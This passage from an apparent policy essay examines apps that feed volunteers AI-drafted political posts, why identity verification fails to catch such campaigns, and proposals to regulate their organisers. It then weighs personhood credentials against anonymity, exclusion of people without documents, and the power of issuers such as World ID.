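3. An app sends each volunteer a draft, and the volunteer approves and posts it with a couple of taps. Some apps may offer points or money.
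4. The software measures the reactions and adjusts the next instruction.

The parts of this system exist. Act.IL, an app that organised supporters to spread political messages, operated until 2022. LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each user to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, describe software that profiles political targets and generates content at scale, but they don't show that volunteers posted it. Kunst and colleagues rightly treat the companies' advertising as evidence only of what the companies claim they can do. Their paper develops a concept and doesn't measure how many posts come from such apps or whether those posts change anyone's mind.

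Verification cannot catch these campaigns because the volunteers don't lie about who they are. The accounts have real owners, ordinary phones and long histories, so the volunteers would pass the same checks of private signals as members of an honest union. Kunst and colleagues argue that a volunteer's quick approval might count as human review under the EU's AI Act, which would remove the duty to label the text.

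Some traces may remain, because thousands of volunteers who respond to the same notification will post a shared message at about the same time. The evidence on personas also suggests that a model working from prompts copies individual styles less well than Kunst and colleagues assume. But each volunteer may post the message only once among many genuine posts, which is a much weaker signal than the repeated posts that embeddings caught in TeleTwin.

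It is also debatable whether a platform should remove such posts. Kunst and colleagues set out the case that these apps can help scattered activists compete with paid advertising, people who write poorly express views they already hold, and dissidents share the risk by speaking at the same moment. They accept this case only if four conditions hold. Poor groups must have access on much the same terms as rich ones. Volunteers must be able to see who is behind the instruction and who pays for it. They must be able to change the text substantially. The organiser must be identifiable and subject to the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

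They conclude that the commercial apps fail all four conditions. That is a sweeping conclusion to base largely on marketing material and a few investigations, but the conditions are useful. A union that openly sends members a draft to rewrite could meet them, while an anonymous lobbyist who uses the same software to simulate a spontaneous outcry would not. The lobbyist's campaign is astroturfing even if every volunteer is sincere.

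Kunst and colleagues therefore want to regulate the organisers, mainly by making companies that run such apps register the way American political action committees do. This seems more practical than judging posts, since the companies advertise openly and depend on app stores. Registration would do little about a campaign that runs its own software privately.

### Anonymity

Verification also has drawbacks for honest people. Whistleblowers, dissidents and customers who fear a lawsuit may need to post anonymously. Adler and colleagues accept that people may stay silent because they believe a site could identify them, even if the cryptography prevents it. They also warn that readers may discount anyone who chooses not to verify, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials.

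They reply that the likely alternative is worse. If AI accounts overwhelm websites, institutions may start to demand legal identity, and a credential that shows only that someone is a real person would then protect privacy. This is persuasive for sites that would otherwise ask for a passport, but less so for sites that now ask for nothing, where any credential is a new demand.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, similarly promised that no checking system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or their username to an outside company, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Huffman ranks government identity checks as the least private option, and Reddit uses them only in countries that require them, such as Britain and Australia.

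World ID has faced the strongest objections. Fortune (2025) reported bans in Spain and Hong Kong, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also lists investigations in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, with fines and orders to delete data in some cases. The company says that it stores no biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Altman told the association that people need time to get used to new technology. That may explain the public's unease, but it doesn't address whether the company collected the scans lawfully.

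### People whom the checks leave out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. An iris scan needs no document but requires a visit to an Orb. Adler and colleagues recommend that sites make credentials optional for basic services and offer another route to vital ones. They also say credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity, if issuers accept other kinds of evidence.

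Purchase checks leave out different people. Someone who received a kettle as a gift or bought it in another shop can't prove a purchase to the site, and neither can a traveller whom a hotel turned away at the door. These exclusions could distort ratings. In Lerman and colleagues' Trustpilot data, unverified reviews were about one star lower on average than verified ones. Some of the gap may come from fake complaints, but some probably comes from honest people whose experience went wrong before they could complete a purchase. A site that counted only verified reviews would lose both. Showing the two averages side by side would avoid this, but readers would have to interpret the difference themselves.

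### Power over identity

A person who loses an account today can usually open another. If the site remembers their credential, a ban works better against an operator, but it also shuts out anyone banned by mistake until the site admits the error. Meta's own estimates imply that roughly one in ten of its removals is wrong. Adler and colleagues, concerned about people who break a rule by accident, say that sites using credentials must make their rules easy to find and understand, but a working appeal would matter at least as much.

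Issuers gain power too, since they decide who can enrol and which sites to serve. Adler and colleagues call for audits, open technical designs and democratic oversight. They also warn that an issuer's own cryptocurrency can complicate its financial relationship with credential holders. World has such a currency, and Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that its foundation sold $52 million of the tokens in 2026. Tools for Humanity is introducing fees for apps that check users through World ID, so its income will grow as more sites demand proof of personhood, whether or not they need it.

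Competition between issuers would limit this power, but each additional issuer a site accepts also gives an operator's recruits another credential to lend.
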